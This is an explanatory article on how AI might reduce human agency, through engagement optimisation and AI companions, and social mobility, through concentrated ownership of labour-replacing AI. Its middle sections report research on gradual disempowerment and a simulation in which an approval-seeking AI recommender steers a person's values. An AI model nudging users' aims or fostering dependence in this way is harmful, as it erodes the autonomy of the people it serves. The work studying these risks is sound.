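# How AI could erode human agency or social mobility in the long run

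## Human agency, social mobility and two ways AI might reduce them

Human agency is people's capacity, individually or collectively, to form their own aims and act on them effectively. Social mobility is movement up or down the scale of income, wealth or status, usually between generations. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could permanently reduce one or both. Those who fear this describe two main ways it might happen.

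One way AI might reduce agency and mobility is by capturing people's attention. A company that sells entertainment or companionship usually earns more the longer its customers stay, so it has a reason to practise engagement optimisation, which means choosing or generating content to maximise the time or attention people give it. AI lets the company cheaply produce a separate stream of stories, games and artificial friends for each customer. Some writers worry that people will leave effort and decisions to machines and spend their days on whatever best holds their attention. These people would still be free to study, organise or start a business, but they would lose the desire to and, in time, perhaps the ability.

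The other way involves who owns the machines. Most people today live by selling their labour, and a poor person who rises usually does so by getting a better job. If machines came to do nearly all paid work better or more cheaply than people, poor people could no longer rise this way, and income would go to whoever owned the machines. Even a gifted child of poor parents would have nothing to sell. The popular name for people stuck in this position is the permanent underclass.

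Both lead to a similar outcome, in which people are fed and safe but can no longer change their own position or their society. Neither would necessarily look like a disaster from outside. Each might also reinforce the other, since people absorbed in entertainment are unlikely to campaign for a share of the machines, and people who can't move up have less reason to turn the entertainment off. If a society in that state could no longer change from within, theorists would call it lock-in.

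### Agency, alone and together

A person with agency has aims of her own, and her actions make some difference. A nurse who decides to retrain as an electrician, pays for the course and gets the work meets both conditions. People fear that engagement optimisation will weaken the first. Someone whose evenings, and then whose opinions, follow whatever a recommendation system shows next may be free to act, but fewer of her aims originate with her. Concentrated ownership would weaken the second condition for people who badly want to move up but find no employer or lender with any use for them.

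Collective agency is the same capacity in a group. Workers exercise it when they strike, and voters when they remove a government. People can lack it even when they have plenty of individual choice. For example, they may choose freely among thousands of films but have no influence over who runs the country. Collective agency can also make up for individual weakness, as when tenants who could never bargain with a landlord alone win a rent law together.

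People can be satisfied with lives they had little part in shaping, so a survey of happiness would be a poor way to detect lost agency. There are several standard national statistics for social mobility but none for agency in this sense.

### How economists measure mobility

Absolute mobility is whether people end up better off than their parents, and relative mobility is whether their rank in income or wealth can differ from their parents' rank. A whole generation can end up better off than its parents, but one person can move up the ranking only if someone else moves down.

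Economists usually measure absolute mobility as the share of children who grow up to earn more than their parents did. In the best-known American estimate, the Harvard economist Raj Chetty and colleagues found that this share fell from about 90 per cent for people born in 1940 to around 50 per cent for those born in the 1980s (recounted in The Straits Times, *Income growth alone won't sustain social mobility in Singapore*, 2026).

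Economists often measure relative mobility by ranking parents by income, ranking their children the same way, and comparing the ranks. If we plot children's ranks against their parents', the slope would be 0 if the two were unrelated and 1 if every child inherited the parent's exact rank. In *Equality of opportunity*, the sociologist Kenworthy gives a slope of 0.34 for Americans born between 1978 and 1983. This means that two children whose parents stood ten percentiles apart would, on average, end up 3.4 percentiles apart.

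A third measure, the intergenerational elasticity, works with amounts of money in place of ranks. It is the number β in the equation

log(child's income) = a + β × log(parents' income),

and it gives the percentage by which a child's income tends to be higher when the parents' income was 1 per cent higher. Winship (2022), in *Economic Mobility in America*, puts it at 0.26 for American men born in 1982–84, against 0.21 for men born in 1949–51, a rise small enough that there may have been no real change. The men in the later group were only in their early thirties when their incomes entered the calculation. That matters, because children of affluent families have faster income growth than others, as Mello, Nybom and Stuhler (2025), in *A Lifecycle Estimator of Intergenerational Income Mobility*, show with long income records from Sweden and the United States. A snapshot taken early in a career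 can therefore make a society look more mobile than it is.

The elasticity and the rank slope can also diverge. The elasticity equals the correlation between the two generations' log incomes multiplied by the spread of the children's incomes relative to the spread of the parents'. If the children's incomes become more spread out but everyone's rank stays the same, the elasticity rises and the rank slope does not change. McGee (2025), in *Sufficient Statistics for Economic Mobility*, cites work in which the two measures followed different trends in the United States over the twentieth century.

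Economists therefore disagree about the recent past, before AI could have had much effect on mobility. After correcting for the career problem, Mello and her co-authors conclude that mobility stayed largely stable in both of their countries despite rising inequality. *Estimating Intergenerational Mobility via A Time-Varying Mixed Copula Method* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the actual pattern of parents' and children's incomes with the pattern expected if the two were unrelated. It finds that American immobility held steady through the 1990s and then rose sharply after 2000. Anyone attributing a future fall in mobility to AI will first need to choose a measure of mobility.

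A UK government review of international studies reports greater relative mobility in the Nordic countries, Australia, Canada and New Zealand than in Britain. But in nearly all the countries that *Intergenerational social mobility across OECD countries* covers, people with highly educated parents tend to earn more than others.

### Two families and a hundredfold boom

Suppose one family owns $10,000 and another owns $1 million. AI then makes the economy far more productive, and both families' wealth grows a hundredfold by the time their children inherit it. The poorer family now has $1 million and the richer one has $100 million.

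Absolute mobility is complete, since every child is far richer than their parents were. Relative mobility is zero, because the families stand in the same order and the ratio between them is still 1 to 100, while the gap in dollars has grown from $990,000 to $99 million. The rank slope and the elasticity for these fortunes are both exactly 1. If the elasticity were 0.26, the figure Winship found for incomes, parents a hundred times richer than their neighbours would on average have children only about 3.3 times richer than the neighbours' children.

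Whether the wealth gap hurts the poorer family depends on what it wants to buy. The family can now afford goods that AI can make plentiful, such as medicine or software. But the richer family can still outbid it by a hundred to one for a house on a particular lake, and the same may be true of political influence. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists about AI is over how much weight to give each of these two kinds of goods.

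American wealth is less rigid than in the example. *Wealth Mobility in the United States* (Van Langenhove, 2025) uses a survey that followed families from 1969 to 2021 and finds slopes of 0.34 to 0.39 between parents' and children's wealth ranks. Even so, only 29 per cent of people move meaningfully in the wealth ranking during their working lives, and most of the movement happens between the ages of 30 and 39.

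Wages are one way families can change their relative wealth. If the child of the family with $10,000 takes a job and saves $20,000 a year for thirty years, she will have $610,000 before any interest. A fortune that stays at $1 million would go from 100 times her family's wealth to about 1.6 times hers. Without the wage, the ratio would stay at 100 if both fortunes earned the same return, and it would widen if the larger fortune earned a better one.

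### Capital, compute and labour

Capital is what people own and use in production, such as factories, data centres and software, and the money used to buy them. The kind of capital that matters most for AI is compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models. National income divides into a labour share, which goes to workers as pay, and a capital share, which goes to owners as profit, interest and rent. People who own no capital get their income only from the labour share.

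Labour-replacing AI is AI that, with robots where needed, does nearly all paid work better or more cheaply than people. Employers would then have little reason to pay a person more than the machine costs. How far labour's share of income would fall depends on how easily capital can replace labour, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution.

At present, some of the people at the top have high incomes from both work and capital. In *The End Of Upward Mobility*, an essay written with Nils Gilman, Milanović (2026) calls this *homoploutia*. About 30 per cent of the top tenth of American earners are also in the top tenth for income from capital. They make up 3 per cent of the population, a share that has risen since the early 1980s. In Mexico the share is below 1 per cent, because the rich mostly live off property, and well-paid doctors and lawyers own too little to join them.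 In the United States, then, people with fortunes often have high salaries too, and some became rich through those salaries, which labour-replacing AI would remove.

That technology does not fully exist yet. In late 2026 the best AI systems perform at expert level in many professional fields, and the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). Among American companies with 250 or more employees, the share using AI rose from 33 per cent in January 2026 to 42 per cent by August.

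### How experts rank the two dangers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest comparison of these dangers with other AI risks. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 participants, from 37 countries, answered between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks. For each one on which they had expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the years to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a global collapse of democracy.

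The experts ranked centralisation of power near the top of the risks they assessed. They rated its severity at 3.47 out of 5 on average, against 3.49 for the three highest-rated risks, and gave it an 18 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies take no new measures. It was among the three most worrying risks for 23.5 per cent of them, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent. One participant called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

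MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's own summary, defines loss of human agency as handing key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that diminish human control, which may leave people disempowered, less able to shape a fulfilling life or "cognitively enfeebled". This risk was not among the five most severe or the experts' five most common worries. Overreliance, a related risk that includes emotional dependence on AI, ranked eighth among the experts' worries but twentieth for severity.

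These results don't show that passivity is harmless. The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, damage to democratic norms and loss of privacy, and a comfortable population that had stopped forming its own aims would score low on most of them. Saeri and his co-authors acknowledge that participants may have found the thresholds easier to picture for security threats than for slow social change. Five years is also a short time for either danger to develop. The percentages are estimates by risk specialists, who may be more worried than other experts and who disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes.

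Large companies say almost nothing in public about either danger. In their companion study, Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of the same 24 risks. The table shows their findings alongside the experts' estimates for a world that makes pragmatic, affordable efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Experts' chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, with pragmatic efforts | Share of the 100 largest companies acknowledging it |
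|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | 35% |
| Centralisation of power | 11% | 0% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% | 3% |
| Loss of human agency | 5–10% | 4% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 5–10% | 6% |
| Discrimination | 5–10% | 41% |

An omission from a company's annual report is weak evidence about what the company does in private, and the sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers that are not publicly traded.

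### Four positions

Some writers hold that AI-made entertainment and companionship, along with the habit of leaving thought to machines, will make most people passive. Others expect the owners of AI models, compute and other capital to get permanently ahead of everyone else, so that nobody can rise through work or talent. Theorists of gradual disempowerment think that even the owners would lose control. They expect humans to lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them, without any sudden takeover. Optimists expect AI to widen opportunity by making expertise, teaching and the means to start a business available to people who could never afford them.

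## The case that AI could keep populations passive

### From Huxley to the "useless class"

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes a world state that keeps order through pleasure. Its citizens have easy sex, a drug with no hangover and films they can feel as well as watch, and hardly any want to rebel. The state in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* relies instead on surveillance and pain. The American media critic Postman (1985) argued in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* that Huxley was the better guide to the United States. He thought Americans were losing the desire to read books, so a government would have no need to ban them.

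Postman objected to television turning news, politics, religion and teaching into entertainment. He didn't mind light programmes, and thought television did least harm when it showed junk. Most news, he wrote, gives people something to talk about but nothing to do. He blamed the telegraph for starting this, because it flooded readers with information they couldn't act on, and he called the balance between information and action the "information-action ratio". A viewer may know a lot and have opinions on a dozen distant crises, but still has little agency if they can't affect any of them.

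Orwell doubted that Huxley's society could last. In a 1940 review, quoted in Christopher Hitchens's foreword to *Brave New World*, Orwell wrote that it would survive a couple of generations at most, because a ruling class that lived for pleasure would soon lose its vitality. His argument depends on people having to do the ruling, so it is weaker if machines can run the factories, offices and army while everyone, including the rulers, enjoys themselves.

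In the twentieth century, even brutal dictatorships paid for schools, hospitals and vaccines because they needed millions of healthy, literate people as workers and soldiers. In *Homo Deus* (2017), a talk about his book of that name, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that states will lose this reason to invest in their people if AI takes over both roles. Those people would form a "useless class", with no economic or military value and therefore no political power. In *The rise of the useless class* (2017), an extract from the book, he supposes that society could still afford to feed them and suggests that one way to keep them content "might be drugs and computer games". He presents this future as a possibility that people can still avoid.

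Harari's useless class loses its power when it loses its work, and entertainment only fills the time afterwards. Postman, by contrast, argued that television entertainment makes people worse at using the jobs and votes they still have. Keeping people in work would therefore help with the problem Harari describes but do little about Postman's.

### From moral agents to moral patients

The philosopher John Danaher makes the most careful version of this argument in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* (2019). He distinguishes moral agency, the capacity to set and pursue moral goals and take responsibility for one's actions, from moral patiency, the capacity to be harmed or benefited. Healthy adults have both, while babies are almost entirely patients. Danaher treats these as matters of degree, and compares agency to a muscle that wastes away without exercise. He expects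 AI to give people fewer occasions to act as agents and less desire to do so.

Danaher's argument has two premises. The first is that anything that suppresses moral agency threatens the foundations of liberal democracy, because individual rights and government by consent assume that people can decide for themselves. The second is that current trends in AI will suppress moral agency. He supports the second premise by going through the parts of life in which adults now exercise agency.

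Danaher begins with work, where people provide for their families, meet other people's needs and develop virtues. A basic income would replace the wages of someone who lost her job to a machine, but she would receive it as a beneficiary. She might turn to politics or public service instead, but Danaher expects officials there to follow recommendations from algorithms that they can't check. An official who refuses someone welfare because the software flagged possible fraud, without knowing why it did, is "little more than a 'rubber stamp'". In private life, people could still make art, get fit and look after their friendships. Danaher thinks AI will intrude here too, and points to dating algorithms and to fitness devices that coax and reward their users. As personal assistants improve, he expects people to hand over more of their own decisions.

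Danaher accepts that people shut out of work and government could still flourish in private. They become passive only if they give up initiative there as well, and this last step has the least support. Chan (2020), in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, objects that Danaher shows only that the temptation exists, and gives no evidence that most people would yield to it. People could decide to rely less on AI assistants.

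### How engagement optimisation works

One reason to expect people to yield is that companies have become good at holding attention. A video app, for example, predicts how long a viewer will watch each video it could show her next, based on what she and similar people watched before. It shows her the video with the highest prediction, records whether she finishes it, skips it or closes the app, and adjusts its predictions accordingly. A heavy user can supply hundreds of these corrections in a day, and nobody at the company needs to know why a particular video holds her attention.

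The software improves at whatever the company measures. It is easy to measure how long someone watches, but much harder to measure whether she is glad the next day that she did. If she watches strangers quarrel for ten minutes and then wishes she hadn't, the ten minutes still count as a success.

Harari uses the e-reader as an example of this process. Amazon can record which pages a Kindle owner reads slowly, which she hurries through and where she gives up. He imagines Amazon adding a camera that reads her face, and later sensors for her blood pressure and brain activity, until the company knows how each sentence affected her.

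The software described so far chooses from a library of existing works. A film has to attract enough viewers to cover its cost, so its makers can't tailor it to any one of them. If AI makes production cheap enough, a film could be made for a single viewer. The AI safety organisation BlueDot, in a summary of the theory of gradual disempowerment, imagines systems that produce what people want before they know they want it. Data on how a person watches could then change the work itself. If a viewer drifts away during slow scenes, the next episode can have fewer of them, and a character she likes can keep returning for as long as she keeps watching. She would also have less in common with her neighbours, who would each be following a different story.

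An AI companion holds attention differently from a video app. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that most people have no easy access to limitless affection, patience and understanding from other humans, and developers can build AI that supplies them. Users tell a companion what is on their minds, so the company behind it learns directly what a video company has to infer. The companion can also message them first, remember their troubles and express sadness when they leave. Giving it up may feel like abandoning a friend, unlike closing a video app. A company could also use these features to help lonely people find human friends. Trials of AI assistants and companions measure which effect is stronger.

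### More content or better content?

AI will certainly produce more entertainment, but quantity alone would make less difference than one might expect. Suppose, as an invented example, that the items in a library hold a viewer's attention for 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, and that these times follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The best of 1,000 items will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean and hold her attention for about 20 minutes. The best of 1,000,000 will be about 4.9 above it and hold her attention for just under 25 minutes, so a thousand times as much content adds about five minutes.

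This is because extreme items are very rare in a normal distribution. For a large number of items N, the best one lies roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, which grows extremely slowly with N. Even among a billion items, the best would be only about 6.1 standard deviations above the mean.

If AI instead made every item more engaging, so that the average item held the viewer for 20 minutes rather than 10, with the same spread, the best of 1,000 items would hold the viewer for about 30 minutes, longer than the best of a million from the old library. The worry about AI therefore depends on AI shifting the whole distribution.

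Better prediction would help the company too. The figures above are for software that always finds the best item, but real software has to guess. If its guesses have a correlation of 0.5 with what the viewer likes, the advantage of choosing from a library falls by half, and the item it picks from 1,000 will hold her for about 15 minutes. Raising the correlation to 0.8 would bring this to nearly 18 minutes, slightly longer than with a million items and a correlation of 0.5. Harari's sensors might therefore matter more than having many more videos.

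Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to explore possible cultural products systematically and to find psychological weaknesses faster than earlier technologies did. If AI learned from each attempt, every round would start from a higher average, which is the kind of shift the example requires. They suggest that the result could be superstimuli, which are artificial, exaggerated versions of things animals evolved to respond to and which provoke a stronger response than the real thing. Some birds, for instance, will try to sit on an oversized artificial egg rather than their own. Nobody knows how much more appealing than today's best entertainment a superstimulus for people could be. The appeal of cultural products may also not follow a normal distribution. If a few items are vastly more appealing than the rest, as with hit songs, the number of items produced would matter more than it does in the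 example.

### Why people might watch more than they want

People often plan to stop watching early and then carry on. Economists explain this by present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Suppose one more hour of a series would give a viewer 10 units of pleasure tonight and cause 14 units of harm tomorrow, through tiredness and undone work. In the morning both are in the future, so she compares 10 with 14 and decides to go to bed on time. At eleven that night the pleasure is immediate. If she gives anything later only 0.6 of its weight, tomorrow's harm feels like 8.4, which is less than 10, and she keeps watching.

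With these numbers, she switches off if the hour is worth less than 8.4 units. Between 8.4 and 14, she watches despite having planned not to. Above 14, she would have planned in the morning to watch. More appealing content would thus first make her watch more than she wants to and then, if it became good enough, make her want to watch that much. A company that maximises viewing time gains in both cases.

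Habit can make the problem worse. After enough evenings, she picks up the phone without deciding to. Neglect also makes her alternatives less attractive, as friends stop inviting her and her guitar playing gets rusty. She might choose the best available option every night and still end up with a life she wouldn't have chosen at the start.

People can limit their viewing by setting a timer, leaving the phone in another room or paying for an app that locks them out. Companies can make money from such apps, so competition doesn't always favour the longest viewing time, though people won't pay for one until they notice that they have a problem.

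### AI that does what people ask

This problem could arise even without a company that profits from attention. AI researchers often call a system safe if it is aligned with human intent, that is, if it does what its users want. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that this standard is too weak because AI can change what people want. A system that seeks a person's approval can help her achieve a difficult aim, or it can nudge her towards aims that are easier to satisfy. She may not notice the nudge, because people can feel in control when they are not. Psychologists, for example, can give people a false sense of having caused an event.

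Mitelut and colleagues define agency by the goals that will remain open to a person. They write it as a sum,

F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(gₖ),

where each g is a goal that would contribute to her well-being, and f scores both its value and her ability to achieve it. In a plain sum, a large gain on one goal can hide the loss of another. Someone whose entertainment keeps getting better while her chances of a career disappear could even have a rising total. They therefore propose a penalty for any action that makes a goal less valuable or harder to reach. A safe AI would maximise this penalised sum together with the user's approval.

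Mitelut and colleagues also built a simple simulation. A simulated person chooses 10,000 times among four options that have the same average reward, while random influences change how much she values each one. Without AI, she keeps choosing all four. They then add an AI that recommends whichever option it predicts she will value most, and each recommendation makes her value that option slightly more. This effect is only 1/200 as large as the random influences, yet she ends up choosing a single option almost every time. The AI never lies to her and has no aims of its own. When they capped how far the AI could change her values, she kept more of her options.

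Such a small push can outweigh random movement because its direction stays the same. Random steps of size 1 mostly cancel out, so after 10,000 of them a value has typically moved by about 100. The same number of steps of 0.005, all in one direction, add up to 50, which is enough to matter. But nothing in the simulation resists the push, whereas real people get bored with what they have too often, and their friends recommend other things. The result shows that a weak influence could be enough under these assumptions, but not whether actual AI systems have such an influence.

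### Culture without "antibodies"

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from individuals to whole cultures. They treat ideas, customs and media as competing for adopters, much as organisms compete to reproduce. Some spread because they help their adopters, and others because they exploit them. In the past, a custom could only become so harmful, because a community it badly weakened would lose out to its rivals and the custom would disappear too. Orwell's objection to Huxley was a version of this idea. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove this limit, since a culture that machines create and pass on could survive without a healthy human community.

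Societies also learn to resist particular dangers. Over several decades, people became more aware of spam, online radicalisation and addiction to games and social media. Kulveit and colleagues call such defences cultural "antibodies" and expect AI to bring new dangers, including "genuinely enchanting digital romantic partners", faster than people can develop antibodies to them. Avoiding AI would also become harder, because once most conversation and entertainment passed through it, anyone who abstained would lose touch with other people.

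In the milder outcome they describe, human culture thrives but has little influence. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have new ways to make and share their art but remain marginal in the states where they live. In the more severe outcome, superstimuli reliably override people's judgement and turn them into "passive consumers of culture".

The case for the severe outcome is theoretical and depends on people's defences falling behind. AI could speed up those defences too, for example by filtering what reaches a person according to rules she set in a calmer moment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to track the change, such as measuring how much widely consumed content is still made by humans and how common and deep people's relationships with AI become.

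### Passivity with and without a plan

AI could keep populations passive without anyone intending it. Postman wrote that there was "no conspiracy" behind television news, because its producers were only doing what works on a screen. Kulveit and colleagues likewise argue that people could lose influence without any scheme by AI systems, as companies pursue profits and individuals pursue what they enjoy. A company that showed its customers only as much as they would approve of the next morning might lose them to a less scrupulous rival.

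A ruler or a company could also want a quiet public. Postman noted that tyrants have always used amusements to pacify discontent, but also needed censorship because some people still cared about serious matters. He imagined how delighted those tyrants would have been with a public that took all politics as a joke. A government with AI could go further by detecting when each citizen becomes angry and offering her a distraction. Harari describes a harsher use of the same monitoring, in which software looks for anyone who breaks her daily routine. A government that did both would combine the distraction Huxley described with the surveillance Orwell described.

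The two versions call for different remedies. If competition is the cause, a legislature could restrict the features that keep people watching, and a company that disliked competing this way might welcome a rule that also bound its rivals. That remedy fails if the government itself wants people distracted. In an intermediate case, politicians planned nothing but find a quiet public convenient and leave the companies alone. All three cases assume that entertainment makes people politically quiet, which studies of television and censorship have tested.

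### Is chosen leisure a loss of agency?

If most people end up spending their days on AI-made entertainment and say they are happy, a liberal may argue that they have lost nothing. On this view, adults are entitled to decide what makes their own lives go well, and a person who chooses games over politics is exercising her agency. Plenty of people now work only because they have to, and Danaher himself accepts that an end to work might free them for better things. Critics who call this leisure passive may simply dislike other people's tastes.

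Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the best-known argument against equating a good life with a pleasant one. Nozick asked readers whether they would plug into a machine for life if it could give them any experiences they liked. Many would refuse because they want to run their own lives and be a certain kind of person, and the machine would give them only the feeling of doing so. By that standard, a contented population could still lack something it cares about. But the example doesn't justify unplugging someone who chose the machine.

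Chan uses the same example, Nozick's experience machine, to argue that the passive future is unlikely. If so many people would refuse perfect pleasure in order to live their own lives, many would also refuse to let an assistant run their lives. The pessimists' best answer is that nobody will face Nozick's choice, which was a single, explicit decision about whether to spend a whole life in the machine. An entertainment company only offers another episode, and a viewer with present bias could refuse the machine without hesitation and still accept the episode every night. Chan accepts that people might give in despite their intentions, but leaves it to Danaher to show that most would.

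Liberals can also distinguish between using one's freedom and losing it. John Stuart Mill, who defended people's right to live as they please, made an exception for a man who sells himself into slavery, because he gives up the freedom that justified leaving him alone. Mitelut and colleagues' definition of agency similarly depends on which goals a person will still be able to pursue. Someone who retires early to play chess keeps her agency if she could take up something else next year. She would lose much of it if she could no longer concentrate, had lost touch with her friends and had no idea what else she might want, even if she had enjoyed every evening. So the liberal reply holds for leisure in general, but not for leisure that destroys the ability to choose differently later.

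It also leaves out collective agency. BlueDot asks how anyone could persuade people to leave their "AI bubble" for a protest. One person who stays at home with her AI companion does no harm to her country's politics, but if nearly everyone did the same, the few who still wanted to change a law would have nobody else to march with.

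## The case that ownership of AI could end social mobility

Supporters of the argument from ownership assume that people would still want to move up in society, but expect that nobody would pay for their work.

### How "permanent underclass" changed its meaning

According to Sun's New York Times essay *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (2026), Americans began using the word "underclass" in the 1960s for factory workers left behind by the postwar boom in automation. By the 1980s the argument had moved to welfare, and Charles Murray's *Losing Ground* (1984) depicted poor Americans as trapped in a culture of poverty. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* applies that idea to AI, arguing that if governments used the profits of AI to support people without jobs, the payments could discourage recipients from changing their lives and so create the underclass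 that governments had hoped to avoid.

Sun describes a theory in San Francisco's AI industry that people have a limited time to build wealth before AI and robots can replace all human labour, after which everyone stays in the class they are in. The Financial Times journalist Shaw (2026) describes the same picture in *¿La IA podrá crear una 'clase baja permanente'?*, with a small elite owning the AI platforms, data centres and energy that run much of the economy. A 23-year-old founder told Sun that people around him see this year as a "last chance to be a part of the innovation".

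In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used "underclass" more narrowly, for people of "lower intellectual ability" who could face unemployment or very low wages. He warned that this group would grow as AI overtook more people. Talent would still matter for a while in his account, unlike in the theory Sun describes, where it would stop mattering for everyone.

Sun reports in *Notes on AI, Labor, and China* (2026) that she interviewed more than fifty researchers, economists and policy experts. People in the industry were gloomier in private than on the record, but most economists and AI experts don't expect a permanent underclass. Engineers may know better than economists what the next model will do, but they aren't necessarily good judges of how employers will respond. Shaw thinks economists should distrust grand stories that rest on so little evidence, though he finds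 a milder version plausible. If the gains go mainly to owners and a few highly skilled employees, other people's skills could lose value and their pay could fall.

### Why money struggles to buy talent

The blogger L Rudolf L set out the reasoning behind this fear in the essay *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most tasks. Rudolf assumes that labour-replacing AI has arrived and asks what money could then buy.

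Rudolf first points out that money today buys factories and computers easily but buys excellent work much less reliably, which favours people who are talented but poor. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, when he started the rocket company Blue Origin. SpaceX began two years later and, by Rudolf's account, had less money for most of its history. Blue Origin now employs about 11,000 people and SpaceX about 13,000, yet SpaceX dominates the industry. A century earlier, the Wright brothers paid for their aeroplane with income from their bicycle shop and beat Samuel Langley, who had far more funding.

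One critic of the essay replied that SpaceX was never short of money, since it had investors, development contracts and sales. A few famous cases also can't show how often talent beats wealth. Start-up investing is better evidence because it happens every day. Wealthy investors let founders with no money keep a large part of a new company, and they would be unlikely to do so if they could get the same results without the founders.

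Rudolf attributes this to the difficulty of hiring. A rich person who knows no physics can't easily tell a brilliant physicist from a merely confident one. Brilliant people are also rare, and many care more about their own projects than about the salary offered to drop them.

### What would change if talent could be copied

A star researcher can work for only one laboratory at a time. If an AI system did her work equally well, anyone with enough chips could run a thousand copies of it. Buyers might still struggle to judge which system was best, but they would need to find only one good model instead of thousands of good people. The price of talent would fall as the copies competed. Within the limits of its safety training, the system would also do whatever work its owner chose, however dull.

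Money would then buy results much more directly, and people without money would no longer have work that the rich needed to bargain for. Suppose, for illustration, that any new company has a 1 per cent chance of success. A fund that pays for 300 companies has about a 95 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Today the fund needs 300 sets of founders and must share the profits with them. If AI ran the companies, the fund would keep all the profits. Someone who could afford only one attempt would still have a 1 per cent chance, so a few poor people might get rich by luck.

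Critics ask why AI would make money decisive when it hasn't been so far. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Google had its own chips, data centres and a huge number of users. Yet OpenAI, a much smaller company, released the chatbot that made the technology famous. The dispute is partly about why small companies can win. If their advantage comes from unusually able people, it would disappear once rivals could run many copies of an equally able AI. If large organisations are slow because of their committees and their fear of harming existing products, a small company using the same AI could still beat them, though its founder would need enough capital to start.

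Cheap intelligence would also make other things relatively scarce, such as electricity, land and permission to build. People who own these would gain, and some of today's rich would fall behind. This weakens the claim that the same families would stay the richest, but people who own nothing scarce would be no better off.

### Equal returns and frozen ranks

*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander's response to Rudolf on Astral Codex Ten, spells out that if everyone had equally good AI advisers, everyone would earn the same rate of return on investments. All fortunes would then grow at the same rate, and the ranking of families by wealth would never change.

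The step also requires families to spend the same share of their wealth. If a family owns W, earns a yearly return r and spends a share s of its wealth each year, then after t years it will own

W × (1 + r − s)ᵗ.

When r and s are the same for two families, the ratio between their fortunes stays constant. If only s differs, the family that saves more gains ground on the other. The families in the earlier example start with $10,000 and $1 million. If both earn 10 per cent a year, but the richer family spends 6 per cent of its wealth each year and the poorer one 2 per cent, the poorer one will catch up after about 122 years.

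So the poorer family could still move up by saving, but only very slowly. In the first year it could spend only $200 of its own money, so it would need a basic income to live on. It would also have to stay thrifty for about four generations while the richer family went on overspending. In practice, the rich find it easier to save because food and rent take up a smaller part of their income.

### The routes that would close

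Rudolf reviews how people without wealth or power have risen and changed the world. Founding a company is the usual choice for ambitious young people with technical skills, and AI has so far made it easier, since a small team can do more without hiring. This route could stay open for a long time if AI remained a tool that needed a person to direct it, but Rudolf thinks it more likely that investors will eventually do without founders.

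Rudolf expects human achievement in the hard sciences to end within a few years, because AI improves fastest where answers can be clearly tested. Moral and political thinkers might last longer. Economists such as Keynes and Hayek owed much of their influence to their worldviews, which nobody can mark as right or wrong. But Rudolf suspects that such ideas have power partly because genius is rare. If AI produced thousands of brilliant ideologies, each would attract less attention, and a human author would struggle to stand out.

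Politics would change least, because most voters will probably want a human to represent them and politicians make the rules about what AI may do. AI could help poorer candidates by making campaigns cheaper, or richer ones if the most expensive systems were much more persuasive. Rudolf also expects political skill to become more valuable inside companies and other organisations, because a leader with expert AI employees would need less expertise of her own. Military conquest has hardly been a route to power since Napoleon, because modern armies need a large industrial base, but cheap drones might make it one again.

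The list leaves out sport and entertainment. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, but people still pay to watch humans play. A gifted footballer from a poor family could still get rich if audiences had money to spend and preferred to watch a person. But these careers have very few places at the top. If one child in 100,000 rose this way, national measures of mobility would barely change.

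### A static Norway or a new aristocracy

Rudolf isn't mainly worried about poverty. He calculates that if American billionaires' wealth doubled 16 times, a roughly 70,000-fold increase, 1 per cent of it would be enough to give every person on Earth $500,000. An economy that doubled every few months would grow that much within several years.

In his best case, the world resembles a richer, more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil, and everyone lives well on the proceeds. Nobody without a great deal of capital can affect the wider world, so most people can only hope to win status among friends and neighbours. People are important because of something they or a relative did before AGI. For example, they might have an uncle who worked at OpenAI.

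In a worse case, AI trillionaires hold almost unchecked power and pass it to their children, and everyone's social rank depends on how much capital their family had when AI replaced labour. The worst case he considers is human extinction, after competition has favoured AI over people for a long time. All of these outcomes also depend on two political claims, that states would have less reason to look after people they no longer needed and that governments are unlikely to redistribute wealth on the necessary scale.

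Landowning aristocracies also looked permanent before 1914. 格隆 (2026), in *硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念*, a Chinese commentary on Sun's essay, describes how quickly Britain's aristocracy lost its position. The British army had about 28,000 officers when the First World War began and commissioned more than 247,000 during it, many of them ordinary soldiers. The top rate of tax on inherited estates rose from 8 per cent in 1894 to 40 per cent in 1919, and about a quarter of England's farmland changed hands between 1918 and 1921. 格隆 predicts a similar fall for today's elites, because AI undermines businesses that depend on exclusive information or a huge staff. Chegg, an American company that helped students with homework, had lost more than 99.5 per cent of its peak value by November 2026.

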